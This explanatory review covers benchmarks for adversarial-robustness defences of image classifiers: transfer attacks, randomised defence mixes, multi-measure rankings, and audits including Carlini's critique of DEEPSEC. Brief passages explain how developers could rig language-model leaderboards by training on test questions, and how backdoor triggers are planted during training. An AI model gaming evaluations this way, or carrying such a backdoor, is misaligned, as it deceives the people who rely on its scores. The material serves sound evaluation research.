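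Two more defences were versions of Trash is Treasure, which alters the incoming picture by using it to attack a helper network, then passes the altered picture to a classifier trained on such pictures. The last two were spiking neural networks, whose activation functions have no ordinary gradient.

For each defence, the researchers kept the most successful of three attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Against the randomised defences, the most successful was MIME, a new attack that averages the gradient over ten random draws of the defence's transformations. They used 1,000 images that all nine networks label correctly when unaltered.

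On average, 21.62% of the adversarial examples made for one defence fooled another, but the rate ranged from 0.4% to 95.7% between pairs of defences. The average was 63% for the six pairs among the three BaRT versions and about 18% for the remaining pairs. Only 0.8% of the examples made for BaRT with one transformation fooled the FAT transformer. No attack succeeded on more than half of the pictures against every defence.

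Shared architecture explains some of the rest. Examples made for the FAT transformer succeeded 78% of the time against a version of Trash is Treasure that also uses a vision transformer as its final classifier. But they also fooled the BaRT models on 44% to 48% of pictures, although BaRT was built on a different type of network, so architecture at best partly predicts whether an attack will transfer.

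The same results show how these defences would score against attacks made for other defences. The middle column of the table gives each defence's accuracy under whichever of the other eight attacks lowered it most.

| Defence | Worst borrowed attack | Attack made for it |
|---|---|---|
| FAT, transformer | 87.2% | 25.0% |
| FAT, ResNet | 82.3% | 52.0% |
| Trash is Treasure, VGG and ResNet | 66.6% | 26.2% |
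| Spiking network, converted from an ordinary one | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Spiking network, trained directly | 62.9% | 1.6% |
| BaRT, ten transformations | 44.4% | 43.5% |
| BaRT, five transformations | 40.0% | 15.0% |
| Trash is Treasure, BiT and transformer | 21.7% | 8.6% |
| BaRT, one transformation | 4.3% | 3.4% |

The converted spiking network ranks fourth under borrowed attacks but has no robustness under its own. BaRT with ten transformations ranks sixth in one column and second in the other. The two columns nearly agree only for two BaRT versions, for which the borrowed attack was made for a third BaRT version. The right-hand column may still overstate robustness, since these attacks ran for only 10 or 20 steps.

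### Choosing a defence at random

Where attacks transfer poorly between networks, a service could defend itself by keeping several networks and picking one at random for each picture. An attacker who knows all of them would still have to guess which one the service will use. RobustBench could not list such a system, because it excludes randomised defences.

Rathbun and colleagues treat the choice as a game. The attacker picks an attack $a$, and the defender draws defence $d$ with probability $\lambda_d$. If $r_{d,a}$ is the accuracy of defence $d$ under attack $a$, the defender wants the probabilities that give the best result against the worst attack:

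$$\max_{\lambda}\ \min_{a}\ \sum_{d}\lambda_d\,r_{d,a}$$

With a finite list of attacks and defences this is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly.

Suppose there are two defences, A and B, and two attacks. Attack $a$ was made for A, and attack $b$ for B.

| Attack | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 10% | 80% |
| $b$ | 80% | 20% |

Defence A alone guarantees 10% accuracy, and B alone guarantees 20%. If the defender uses A with probability $p$, expected accuracy is $80-70p$ per cent under attack $a$ and $20+60p$ per cent under attack $b$. Both equal 47.7% at $p=6/13$, or about 0.46. At any other $p$, one of the attacks lowers expected accuracy below 47.7%, so this is the best guarantee, and it is more than double the 20% from B alone.

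Suppose the attacker can also make a third attack, $c$, against both defences at once. It leaves A at 25% and B at 35%, so it is less effective against A than $a$ is and less effective against B than $b$ is. Under $c$, expected accuracy is $35-10p$, which is only 30.4% at the old mix. The defender now does best by using A less often, at $p=3/14$, which guarantees 32.9% because $b$ and $c$ both leave that accuracy. The gain over the better single defence falls from 27.7 points to 12.9, although $a$ and $b$ transfer as badly as before. Measuring transfer only with attacks made against one defence at a time therefore overstates the benefit of mixing.

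The real defences show the same effect. Rathbun and colleagues built an attack called MAGE, which combines the gradients of two defences and adjusts their weights as it runs, and tried it on every pair in a pool of seven CIFAR-10 defences. The accuracies they report imply that if the attacker had only the seven attacks that each target one defence, the best mix of defences would guarantee 64.3% accuracy. With the paired attacks included, their mix kept 56.37%. On Tiny ImageNet, with four defences, the same comparison gives 38.3% and 22.36%. A little of each drop arises because they chose the mix's probabilities on one set of pictures and tested them on another.

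The mix still beats the best single defence by about 11 points on both data sets. That defence kept 45% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Tiny ImageNet in this experiment. Choosing among the same defences with equal probability gave 51.64% and 18.25%, so roughly half or more of the gain does not require game theory.

A ranking of individual defences cannot identify which ones are useful in a mix. The best CIFAR-10 mix used the converted spiking network for 27% of pictures, although this network would score 0% on a leaderboard and nobody would pick it. It helps the mix because attacks on the other defences mostly fail on it, and an attacker who targets it does less damage to the others.

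There are two reasons to treat the 56.37% guarantee as optimistic. First, MAGE works poorly against more than two networks. In a test on three undefended networks, their averaged prediction was still right for 54.6% of pictures, so a better attack on several defences at once could lower the guarantee. Second, the guarantee covers only a single attempt. If an altered picture fools A but not B, and the service draws A with probability 0.46 each time, an attacker who submits the picture three times has an 84% chance of getting it past the service at least once.

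### Voting and rejecting

Rathbun and colleagues report much larger gains, 37.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 45.65 on Tiny ImageNet, though their conclusion swaps the two figures. These gains depend on voting and rejection as well as random choice. The defender draws a random group of networks, lets them vote on the label, and rejects the picture as adversarial if labels tie for the most votes. This raised the reported robustness to 82.31% on CIFAR-10 and 57.40% on Tiny ImageNet, while voting without rejection reached only about 63% and 24.5%.

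The 82.31% score counts rejected adversarial examples as successes for the defender. With two networks, an adversarial example that fools only one produces a tie, and the system rejects it. Low transfer between the networks therefore almost guarantees a high score, even though the user gets no answer. RobustBench counts only correct labels, so the score can't be compared with those on its leaderboard. It may still be the right measure for a service that can send doubtful pictures to a person. The system also rejects or mislabels more unaltered pictures, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.9%, compared with 96.2% for voting without rejection.

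Defences that can reject a picture look especially robust when the attack doesn't take rejection into account. Rathbun and colleagues ran MAGE on pairs of undefended networks that rejected any picture they disagreed about. The pairs withstood the attack on 60.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 85.3% of Tiny ImageNet pictures. The researchers then changed the attack so that, if one network already gave a wrong label, it pushed both networks towards that label to make them agree. The pairs then withstood it on only 10.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 0% of Tiny ImageNet pictures.

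### What the attacker's stand-in has to resemble

In the game, the attacker knows every network in the pool. Many real attackers know less and must compute adversarial examples on a stand-in model, which they download or train themselves.

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, surveyed recent attacks according to what the attacker must know about the model, its training data, its training method and its defence. They concluded that knowing the training data and training method is crucial if the attacker does not have the model, but adds little if the attacker does. On undefended networks, transfer attacks that use both are nearly as successful as white-box attacks. On ImageNet, one attack fooled the target on 93.48% of pictures when the attacker had the training data and method but not the model, and a version that used the model itself reached 97.82%.

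The evidence for the importance of training data is less direct. On CIFAR-10, an attack built with other data caused an error rate of 47%, and one built with the real training data caused 93%. But these were different attacks on different networks, and the first target was a custom model, so the data may not explain the whole gap.

The survey has the least evidence on defended networks. None of the ImageNet transfer attacks it compares had been tried on one. On CIFAR-10, the best transfer attack caused errors on 41% to 52% of pictures for four networks trained on adversarial examples from other models. For a network with standard adversarial training the figure was 21.6%, and that network already gets 12.9% wrong without an attack. Fenaux and Kerschbaum report an average of 47.52% for the five networks, but their individual figures average 42.5%. They also note that this attack's overall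 score matches those of white-box attacks on defended models, but the white-box attacks were mostly tested on stronger defences from RobustBench, so the match does not show that transfer attacks are equally dangerous.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) filled much of this gap by testing 14 attacks that need no access to the target's weights on nine ImageNet defences from RobustBench. It used 5,000 images and the leaderboard's perturbation budget of 4/255. Some of the attacks only transfer adversarial examples from a substitute model, while others also query the target.

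Attacks that rely on stand-in models almost all failed against defended models when the stand-ins were undefended. LGV, a leading transfer attack, succeeded on 90% of pictures against an undefended ResNet-50 but on only 2.9% against a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training. Against Swin-L, a large transformer that was the most robust of the nine models under AutoAttack, LGV succeeded on 1.0%, while AutoAttack, with full access to the model, succeeded on 26%. Running five times as many iterations raised the transfer attacks' success rate against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 by at most about three percentage points.

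The attackers in this test used poor stand-in models, so the result does not show that adversarial training nearly solves the problem for companies that keep their weights secret. Djilani and colleagues repeated the experiment with adversarially trained stand-ins.

| Attack | Target | Undefended stand-in | Adversarially trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHOST | Undefended ResNet-50 | 49.36% | 17.95% |
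| BASES | Undefended ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| TREMBA | Undefended ResNet-50 | 89.56% | 67.54% |
| GHOST | Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES | Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |

GHOST computes its examples on random variations of one surrogate model. BASES combines several surrogates and uses the target's outputs to weight them, and TREMBA also queries the target. The change of surrogate raised BASES's success rate against Swin-L tenfold, to almost half of AutoAttack's, but lowered every attack's success rate against the undefended network.

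The GHOST rows are the clearest evidence in this part of the literature that an attacker benefits from knowing how the target was trained, because both stand-ins had the same architecture and differed in training. The BASES result is harder to interpret because one of its new stand-ins was Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L from the same paper, so the attacker had a model unusually close to the target.

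Djilani and colleagues also compared networks' gradients on 1,000 pictures. Adversarially trained networks had gradients more like one another's than like those of undefended networks, even when their architectures were very different. This is a plausible explanation for the pattern in the table, because an alteration that moves one network towards an error is more likely to do the same to a network that responds similarly to changes in a picture.

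Djilani and colleagues found that defences which did better against AutoAttack generally also did better against attackers without access to the model, which supports using one standard white-box test in a benchmark. This relation disappears among the four strongest networks with the same type of defence, where a difference of a point or two under AutoAttack does not predict which network better withstands transfer attacks.

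The entry ranked second under AutoAttack, with 58.50% robust accuracy, was a clear exception to the pattern. It combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to recover clean accuracy. Against seven of the 14 attacks, it did worse than networks with plain adversarial training that ranked 15 or more places lower. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network is the cause, since examples made on undefended stand-in models tend to fool ordinary networks. They did not test the two networks separately, but the explanation fits their other results. Several lower-ranked entries would have been better choices for protecting a model with secret weights.

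## Comparisons on several measures at once

A ranking by robust accuracy leaves out clean accuracy, robustness under other norms and kinds of attack, calibration, fairness between classes, compute requirements and variation between training runs. The top-ranked defence may do poorly on any of these.

### What the column leaves out

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured how adversarial training affects several of these properties by comparing 11 adversarially trained ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of corresponding architectures. Both robustness rows in the table give accuracy on altered pictures divided by clean accuracy.

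| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Robustness to attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Only the first two differences are significant at the usual 5% level. The other three are small enough that chance could explain them.

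A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Calibration matters to any service that passes low-confidence pictures to a person. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For example, if a model makes 600 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and 400 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right, its error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

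The effect of adversarial training on calibration depends on the networks compared. An earlier study found that it improved calibration. When Hesse and colleagues repeated that comparison with similar ResNets, adversarial training lowered the expected calibration error from 0.27 to 0.09. But across their own 11 pairs of networks, it made a combined calibration measure slightly worse.

Average robust accuracy can also hide a class that the defence hardly protects. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the accuracy of the worst class and the normalised standard deviation, which is the spread of the class accuracies divided by their average. If one defence gets 50% in every class and another gets 80% in half the classes and 20% in the rest, both average 50%, but their worst-class accuracies are 50% and 20% and their normalised deviations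 are 0 and 0.6. Worst-class accuracy is noisy on CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test pictures per class, so the paper uses the worst tenth of the classes there. The normalised deviation can improve even when the classes move further apart, for example if the average rises from 40% to 50% while the spread grows from 10 points to 12.

Hesse and colleagues use a model's parameter count to estimate the computing resources it needs. Across 326 models, this count had a rank correlation above 0.85 with both memory use and the number of arithmetic operations. The estimate can fail for defences that do extra work on each picture, such as Trash is Treasure, because a parameter count does not reflect the time this work takes.

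Variation between runs is the hardest of these to find in published rankings. Training starts from random values, so each run produces a somewhat different network. A leaderboard entry is normally a single network, so a lead of half a point could be due to chance.

### When a less robust defence is the better choice

Two of the defences that Rathbun and colleagues tested show how clean accuracy can change which defence someone would choose. A ResNet with friendly adversarial training had 81.89% clean accuracy and 52.00% robust accuracy. BaRT with ten random transformations had 92.50% clean accuracy and 43.50% robust accuracy. A leaderboard sorted by robust accuracy would put the ResNet 8.5 points ahead.

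If an attacker alters a share $p$ of the pictures, the expected accuracies in per cent are

$$81.89-29.89p\ \text{ for the ResNet}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 92.50-49.00p\ \text{ for BaRT.}$$

They are equal when $19.11p=10.61$, so BaRT gives more correct answers unless attackers alter more than about 55.5% of the classifier's inputs.

Errors under attack may be more expensive than ordinary ones. If each costs $c$ times as much, the break-even share becomes

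$$p=\frac{10.61}{10.61+8.5c}$$

With $c=10$, the ResNet is already the better choice when attackers alter 11% of the pictures.

The 55.5% figure is probably too low for these two networks. Rathbun and colleagues measured robust accuracy only on pictures that all nine of their networks label correctly when unaltered, but the clean accuracies also count pictures that the networks get wrong. If each network withstood attacks at the same rate on every picture it gets right, robust accuracy over all pictures would be about 42.6% for the ResNet and 40.2% for BaRT, and the break-even share would be about 82%. A calculation like this needs clean and robust accuracy from the same test pictures.

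### Comparisons that need no weights

Some choices do not depend on $p$ or $c$. One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A reader who cares only about those measures has no reason to choose the dominated defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BaRT, one transformation | 98.40% | 3.40% |
| BaRT, five transformations | 95.30% | 15.00% |
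| BaRT, ten transformations | 92.50% | 43.50% |
| FAT, ResNet | 81.89% | 52.00% |
| FAT, transformer | 92.36% | 25.00% |
| Spiking network, converted | 91.54% | 0.00% |
| Trash is Treasure, BiT and transformer | 90.10% | 8.60% |
| Spiking network, trained directly | 81.16% | 1.60% |
| Trash is Treasure, VGG and ResNet | 76.60% | 26.20% |

BaRT with ten transformations dominates the last five defences in the table. No defence dominates any of the first four, so choosing among those four requires judging how much each kind of accuracy matters.

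If the published figures are taken at face value, BaRT with one transformation has the highest expected accuracy when attackers alter less than about 13% of the pictures. BaRT with ten transformations is best from there to 55.5%, and the ResNet is best above that. BaRT with five transformations is never best, although no other model dominates it. It would still suit someone who needs at least 95% clean accuracy and wants as much robustness as possible within that limit.

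Dominance can depend on very small differences. The FAT transformer trails BaRT with ten transformations by 0.14 points in clean accuracy, or 14 pictures in 10,000. With 15 more correct answers it would no longer be dominated, but few people would want it because it would still be 18.5 points behind under attack. Dominance is also defined here for defences used alone, so it rules out the converted spiking network even though that network is useful in a random mix.

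Adding measures makes dominance rarer. If two defences are equally likely to win on each of $k$ unrelated measures, the first dominates the second with probability $1/2^k$. That is one in four for two measures and one in 512 for nine. Real measures are often correlated, which makes dominance less rare than this, but a long list of measures can still leave nearly every defence undominated.

### Nine kinds of attack

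The Defence Optimality Index in *Adversarial Frontiers* covers many perturbation budgets but gives a separate ranking for each norm. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, combined different kinds of attack in one score. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against 180 attacks, made up of nine attack types at 20 strengths each.

Three of the attack types use the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Two others move pixels slightly (StAdv and elastic attacks), one shifts colours, and two alter the picture in JPEG's compressed form. The last attack type limits the change by a distance called LPIPS, which compares pictures using a neural network's internal signals and matches human judgements of similarity better than the norms do.

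Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so a raw average would penalise every model for the hardest ones. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy under attack $P$ by the accuracy of a small network trained against that very attack:

$$\mathrm{CR}(f,P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

The benchmark's competitiveness ratio is a model's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the reference accuracy $\mathrm{acc}^{*}$, which is averaged over three training runs of a ResNet-18. A model with 30% accuracy where the reference network gets 60% scores 50, and one with 2% where the reference gets 40% scores 5. The benchmark ranks models by their average ratio over all attacks and, separately, by their lowest ratio.

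| Place | Average ratio | Clean accuracy | Lowest ratio | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 67.76 | 88.87% | 3.30 | 72.47% |
| Second | 65.44 | 91.79% | 3.04 | 71.58% |
| Third | 63.54 | 81.45% | 2.47 | 72.14% |

The three models with the highest worst-case scores rank fourth, fifth and sixth by average score. They also have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16 models.

A worst-case score of 3.30 means that at least one attack reduces the model's accuracy to 3.3% or less. Random guessing among ten classes gives 10%, as does a classifier that always predicts the same class. That classifier would top the worst-case ranking with a score of at least 10, though the benchmark's rules exclude it because its gradients are zero. Compared with that score, the gap between 3.30 and 2.47 means little, since every model fails badly against some attack in the set.

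Part of the reason is that the set of attacks is so wide. The ℓ∞ attacks go up to 0.1, about three times the usual budget of 8/255, and the ℓ2 attacks go up to five times the usual 0.5. The pixel-shifting attacks were the hardest overall. The model ranked seventh on the overall average had the best average ratio on elastic attacks, 38.48, and the model ranked sixth had the best on StAdv, 50.35.

The average gives each of the 180 attacks the same weight as the unaltered pictures, regardless of how likely the attack is. Clean accuracy therefore counts for one part in 181, far less than most users would give it. Two of the nine attack types use JPEG compression, so together they count twice as much as colour shifts.

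The decision to stop training early can also depend on whether a network is judged by its average or its worst case. When Dai and colleagues trained a network for longer against LPIPS attacks, its average ratio generally rose, but its worst ratio fell because of elastic attacks.

A third score, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. The model ranked second on the average score has a much better constant than the model ranked first (458 against 1,901; lower is better). But the constant is hard to compare between defences, because it starts from the attacks that each defence used in training. One of the leading models on the worst-case score used no attacks in training, and its excellent constant of 1.75 drops to zero if the definition of "similar difficulty" changes from 3% to 1%.

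Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tests leading CIFAR-10 models under three norms together with semantic and spatial changes, and reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. Newer defences have therefore not solved the problem.

### Nine qualities and one score

*Beyond Accuracy* ranks 326 ImageNet classifiers by a combined score called QUBA. It uses the five measures in the first table of this section and four others: accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture such as sketches, reliance on the object instead of the background, reliance on shape instead of texture, and the number of parameters. Because the measures have different scales, the score counts how many standard deviations a model lies from the average on each one:

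$$\mathrm{QUBA}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's value on measure $i$, $w_i$ is the weight, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the collection of models, excluding the top and bottom tenth. Measures for which lower is better get a minus sign. The three robustness measures have a weight of 1/3 each, object and shape reliance 1/2 each, and the other four 1 each. The weights add up to 6, so robustness to attack has one eighteenth of the total weight.

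Hesse and colleagues measured adversarial robustness with FGSM and ten-step PGD. The five models with the highest QUBA scores had clean accuracies between 85% and 88%, and none of them used adversarial training.

The researchers then replaced the two attacks with AutoAttack. The two robustness measures had a fairly high rank correlation of 0.64, yet adversarially trained models took all top five places in the combined ranking, with clean accuracies of only 73% to 77%.

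The cause is the division by the standard deviation. AutoAttack breaks nearly every ordinary network, so the mean robustness fell from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. A network that keeps 0.70 of its accuracy under AutoAttack is now about 22 standard deviations above the mean. At a weight of one eighteenth, that adds about 1.2 to its total score, and the new top five have total scores of 1.27 to 1.45. Under the milder test, a typical adversarially trained network had a robustness of 0.52, which added only about 0.16. Robustness therefore went from a minor part of the score to most of it, although its stated weight stayed the same.

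Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that AutoAttack is not the most suitable test for their benchmark, and add that different weights would easily correct the effect. But their own results give a reason to distrust the milder test. They trained 19 networks with a recipe called A1, which uses 600 passes through the data and strong data augmentation but no adversarial training. These networks scored 0.47 on the milder test, nearly as high as the adversarially trained ones, but 0.05 under AutoAttack. The milder test overstated their robustness because it missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. It would make more sense to keep AutoAttack and change the scaling.

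The two tests evidently differed in more than the attack. The adversarially trained networks' average robustness rose from 0.52 to 0.68 under AutoAttack, although a stronger attack at the same budget should lower it. AutoAttack probably ran at a smaller budget, which makes the A1 networks' drop even more striking.

The combined ranking had passed two other checks. When Hesse and colleagues recomputed the means and standard deviations from random sets of 100 models, the average rank correlation between the resulting rankings was 0.97. Doubling the weight of one group of measures usually changed the top five only slightly. Neither check could have shown that changing the attack would replace all five top models.

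Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy, as the paper does, can also give a worse model a higher score. The FAT ResNet's ratio is 52.00/81.89, or 0.63. A defence with 60% clean accuracy and 42% robust accuracy would have a ratio of 0.70, even though the ResNet is more accurate on both measures.

### Combining ranks is also a choice

A benchmark could avoid the problem of scales by ranking the defences on each measure and then combining the ranks. Hesse and colleagues decided against this because ranks ignore how large the differences are and change whenever someone adds a model. An example with three invented defences shows a further difficulty.

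| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 55% | 400 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 900 |
| C | 85% | 60% | 600 |

A beats B on two of the three measures, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Any ranking of the three must therefore place at least one above another that beats it on most measures.

Averaging the ranks gives a three-way tie, because each defence is first once, second once and third once. Averaging the scores, with speed as a share of the fastest, puts B first. If the inventors of C then submit a slightly worse copy with 84% clean accuracy, 58% robust accuracy and 500 pictures per second, nobody should choose it, because C dominates it. But adding the copy changes the average ranks to 2.67 for A, 2.33 for B and 2 for C, so C wins outright. This would matter in practice on leaderboards that list several variants of one training recipe.

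Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one, have long known of such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet three modest conditions for every possible set of input rankings: following unanimous preferences, ordering any two options without regard to a third, and not simply copying one of the inputs. According to *Metritocracy* (2025), Zhang and Hardt proved a version of this result for benchmarks in 2024.

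The theorem applies only if the measures can rank the models in any way. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies when measures are similar enough that the theorem no longer applies. One such case is when the models can be placed along a line so that each measure's scores peak at one point and fall on both sides. With three defences, this requires that one of them never comes last, but in the table each comes last once. Defences that trade clean accuracy for robustness might fit on such a line if those were the only measures, but speed need not follow the same order.

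### How easily a model can reach first place

Some rules for combining scores are also easier for a developer to exploit than others. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues studied this in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (May 2026), using two collections of language-model tests. MMLU has 57 subjects, with results for 22 models, and BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models.

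They supposed that a developer trains a model on the test questions of some tasks, which raises its score on those tasks to 100% and changes nothing else. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tasks needed to put it in first place. The table shows the median across all models, as a share of all tasks.

| Rule | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 28% | 54% |
| Median score | 40% | 50% |
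| Pairwise majority | 51% | 50% |
| Mean win rate | 78% | 92% |

Pairwise majority ranks a model first if, against each rival, it does at least as well on at least half of the tasks. Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on a task, averaged over the tasks.

When models are ranked by mean score, a few large gains can make up for weakness everywhere else. A model that trails the leader by an average of 10 points over 57 subjects is 570 points behind in total. If it scores 40% on ten of those subjects, its developer can gain 600 points by cheating to reach 100% on them, which is enough to take the lead. When models are ranked by mean win rate, a 60-point gain on a subject counts no more than a one-point gain that overtakes the same rivals, so the developer has to cheat on many more subjects.

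These medians describe models in the middle of the table, whose developers have little prospect of first place. The difference between the two ranking rules is less clear near the top. On MMLU, 14% of models could reach first place by cheating on at most five subjects if ranked by mean score, and 5% if ranked by mean win rate, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. A model's mean win rate also depends on which other models are compared. HELM, the project that supplied the MMLU results, first used mean win rate but chose mean scores for a new set of tests in 2025, partly for this reason and partly because small differences in scores could change the win rate too much.

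The study's percentages do not apply to adversarial defences. Training against an attack never gives 100% robust accuracy and often lowers accuracy under other attacks, whereas the study assumes that other scores stay the same. Training against a known attack is also a legitimate defence, unlike training on test answers. The same mechanism still applies when a benchmark averages robust accuracy over four norms, because a large gain in one norm can hide a failure in another. If the benchmark instead uses the lowest of the four accuracies, a defence can raise its score only by improving where it is weakest.

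Listing the share of test attacks that each defence used in training, as MultiRobustBench does, would help here. The defence ranked first by average had trained on 8.84% of these attacks and the runner-up on 2.76%, so neither owed its rank to training on most of the test attacks.

### The case for a single ranking

A single column of scores is easy to read and gives researchers a common target. Croce and colleagues built RobustBench partly because an earlier site that collected claims about defences no longer gave a full picture of the field. Researchers often tested new attacks on the same few public models, only two each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and some attacks may have overfitted to them. RobustBench's open leaderboard compared more than 80 models under the same test.

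A single ranking also makes selective reporting harder. Suppose ten defences are equally good and nine unrelated measures rank them at random. Any given defence then has a 61% chance of coming first on at least one measure, which its developers could emphasize in their paper. A single ranking prevents this only if the measures are fixed before anyone sees the results, and a fixed table with nine columns gives the same protection if every paper has to print all of it.

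For security, a benchmark should use the worst case over attacks, not an average like DEEPSEC's, because an attacker will use whichever attack works. This reasoning doesn't extend to clean accuracy, speed or calibration, because an attacker doesn't choose which of those matters to the user.

### What could replace one column

A worst-case score should be computed picture by picture. If a defence keeps 60% accuracy under each of two attacks, but the attacks succeed on entirely different pictures, it classifies only 20% of the pictures correctly under both. Taking the lower of the two accuracy scores would still give 60%. Even a correctly computed worst case stops being useful when every defence scores close to zero, as MultiRobustBench found, so the set of attacks has to match what the defence is supposed to withstand.

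The Pareto set is the list of defences that no other defence dominates, and finding it requires no weights. It works well with two or three measures, and it reduced Rathbun and colleagues' nine defences to four. It gives no basis for choosing among those four, and with many measures it may exclude almost no defences.

Stated weights do lead to a choice, but they work best when they represent something a user can estimate, such as the share of inputs that attackers alter or the loss an error causes. A weight of one eighteenth on a standardised score is much harder to judge. A benchmark that publishes its raw measurements lets users apply their own weights. It can also show the range of weights over which each defence comes first, as in the example with BaRT and the ResNet.

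Intervals on ranks deal with a different problem, that neighbouring entries may be too close to separate. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, studied rankings of language models based on people's votes between pairs of answers. In one set of 57,477 votes, reversing three carefully chosen votes put a different model first. Making two models change places with no overlap between their confidence intervals took on average 13 times as many changes.

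Defence rankings rest on counts of test pictures, so the calculation is different. The two leading CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 have best known robust accuracies of 73.71% and 73.10%, a gap of 61 pictures in 10,000. Both models are tested on the same pictures, so the uncertainty depends on how many pictures only one of them gets right. If that is 5% of the pictures, the standard error of the gap is about 0.22 points and the lead is probably real. If it is 15%, the standard error is about 0.39 points and the lead could be chance. Publishing the benchmark's results for each picture could settle this. To cover variation between training runs as well, each defence would have to be trained several times, which would take a lot of computation for a leading defence that used 300 million synthetic images.

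## Audits of published evaluations

Researchers have audited published robustness figures in two ways. Some counted how papers tested their defences, and others repeated particular tests with better attacks.

### How papers test defences

Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS 2019, ICLR 2020 and ICML 2020). Twelve reported results at a single perturbation budget, five at a few budgets, and five over a wide range. Three of the last five were about randomised smoothing, which produces a radius for every image, and a fourth used learning theory to derive an error bound at every budget. Only one of the 22 papers measured robust error over the whole range without relying on randomisation. Readers of most of the others could not tell whether two defences would rank differently at another budget.

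For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected a large set of defences against adversarial examples to test language models as attackers. They found 1,652 papers in ten years of preprints that seemed to propose defences, then chose 211 that published code and differed in ways that matter to an attacker. They got the code of only 46 to run. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and the researchers stress that such a failure is not evidence of an error in the paper. However, an outsider can't easily check the other 165 papers.

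*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

The most detailed recent count comes from a neighbouring field, defences against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training, such as a small patch that makes the model label any picture containing it "cat". *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers and lists 140 defences tested on one kind of data, such as pictures or text, and 20 tested on several. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. Papers typically tried one to five attacks, and the review dates the newest of the five most popular attacks to 2021.

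About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. But the review's introduction says such tests are almost never done, so many of those papers may not have run a full attack.

Abad and colleagues also ran 16 of the defences themselves, and the results depended heavily on the dataset. On MNIST, the defence PDB kept clean accuracy near 99% while the trigger worked less than 10% of the time. On ImageNet, only Metasift was usable, with the trigger working at most 1% of the time and clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, against a stealthier attack, Metasift stopped the trigger only by cutting clean accuracy below 10%. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time in total, which helps explain why single papers test so little.

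### What DEEPSEC set out to do

*DEEPSEC* (Ling, Ji and colleagues, 2019) describes a software platform meant to replace scattered tests with a uniform one. The platform measures how vulnerable a model is and compares attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its website lists 16 attacks, eight aimed at a chosen wrong class and eight at any wrong class, and 13 defences meant to cover every category. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

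Ling and colleagues concluded that most of the defences could resist some attacks and that the detectors they tested were about equally good. They also found that larger alterations were not necessarily easier to detect. Combining several defences did not improve protection overall, but it raised the lower bound on how well the individual defences worked.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher then at Google, disputed nearly all of this. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019), he called the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". He presented the critique as a poster at the same conference.

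### Carlini's objections to the design

Carlini's main objection was that DEEPSEC never attacked the defences. It made adversarial examples for an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones, so it measured only transfer. In a discussion on the project's GitHub page, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), he compared this to inventing a processor that stores the bytes of a number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on it, but the processor would be no more secure, because an attacker could rewrite the malware.

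DEEPSEC then averaged the results over attacks. On CIFAR-10, a simple form of adversarial training had the best average, although under earlier direct attacks it had been less robust than PGD-based adversarial training in every norm.

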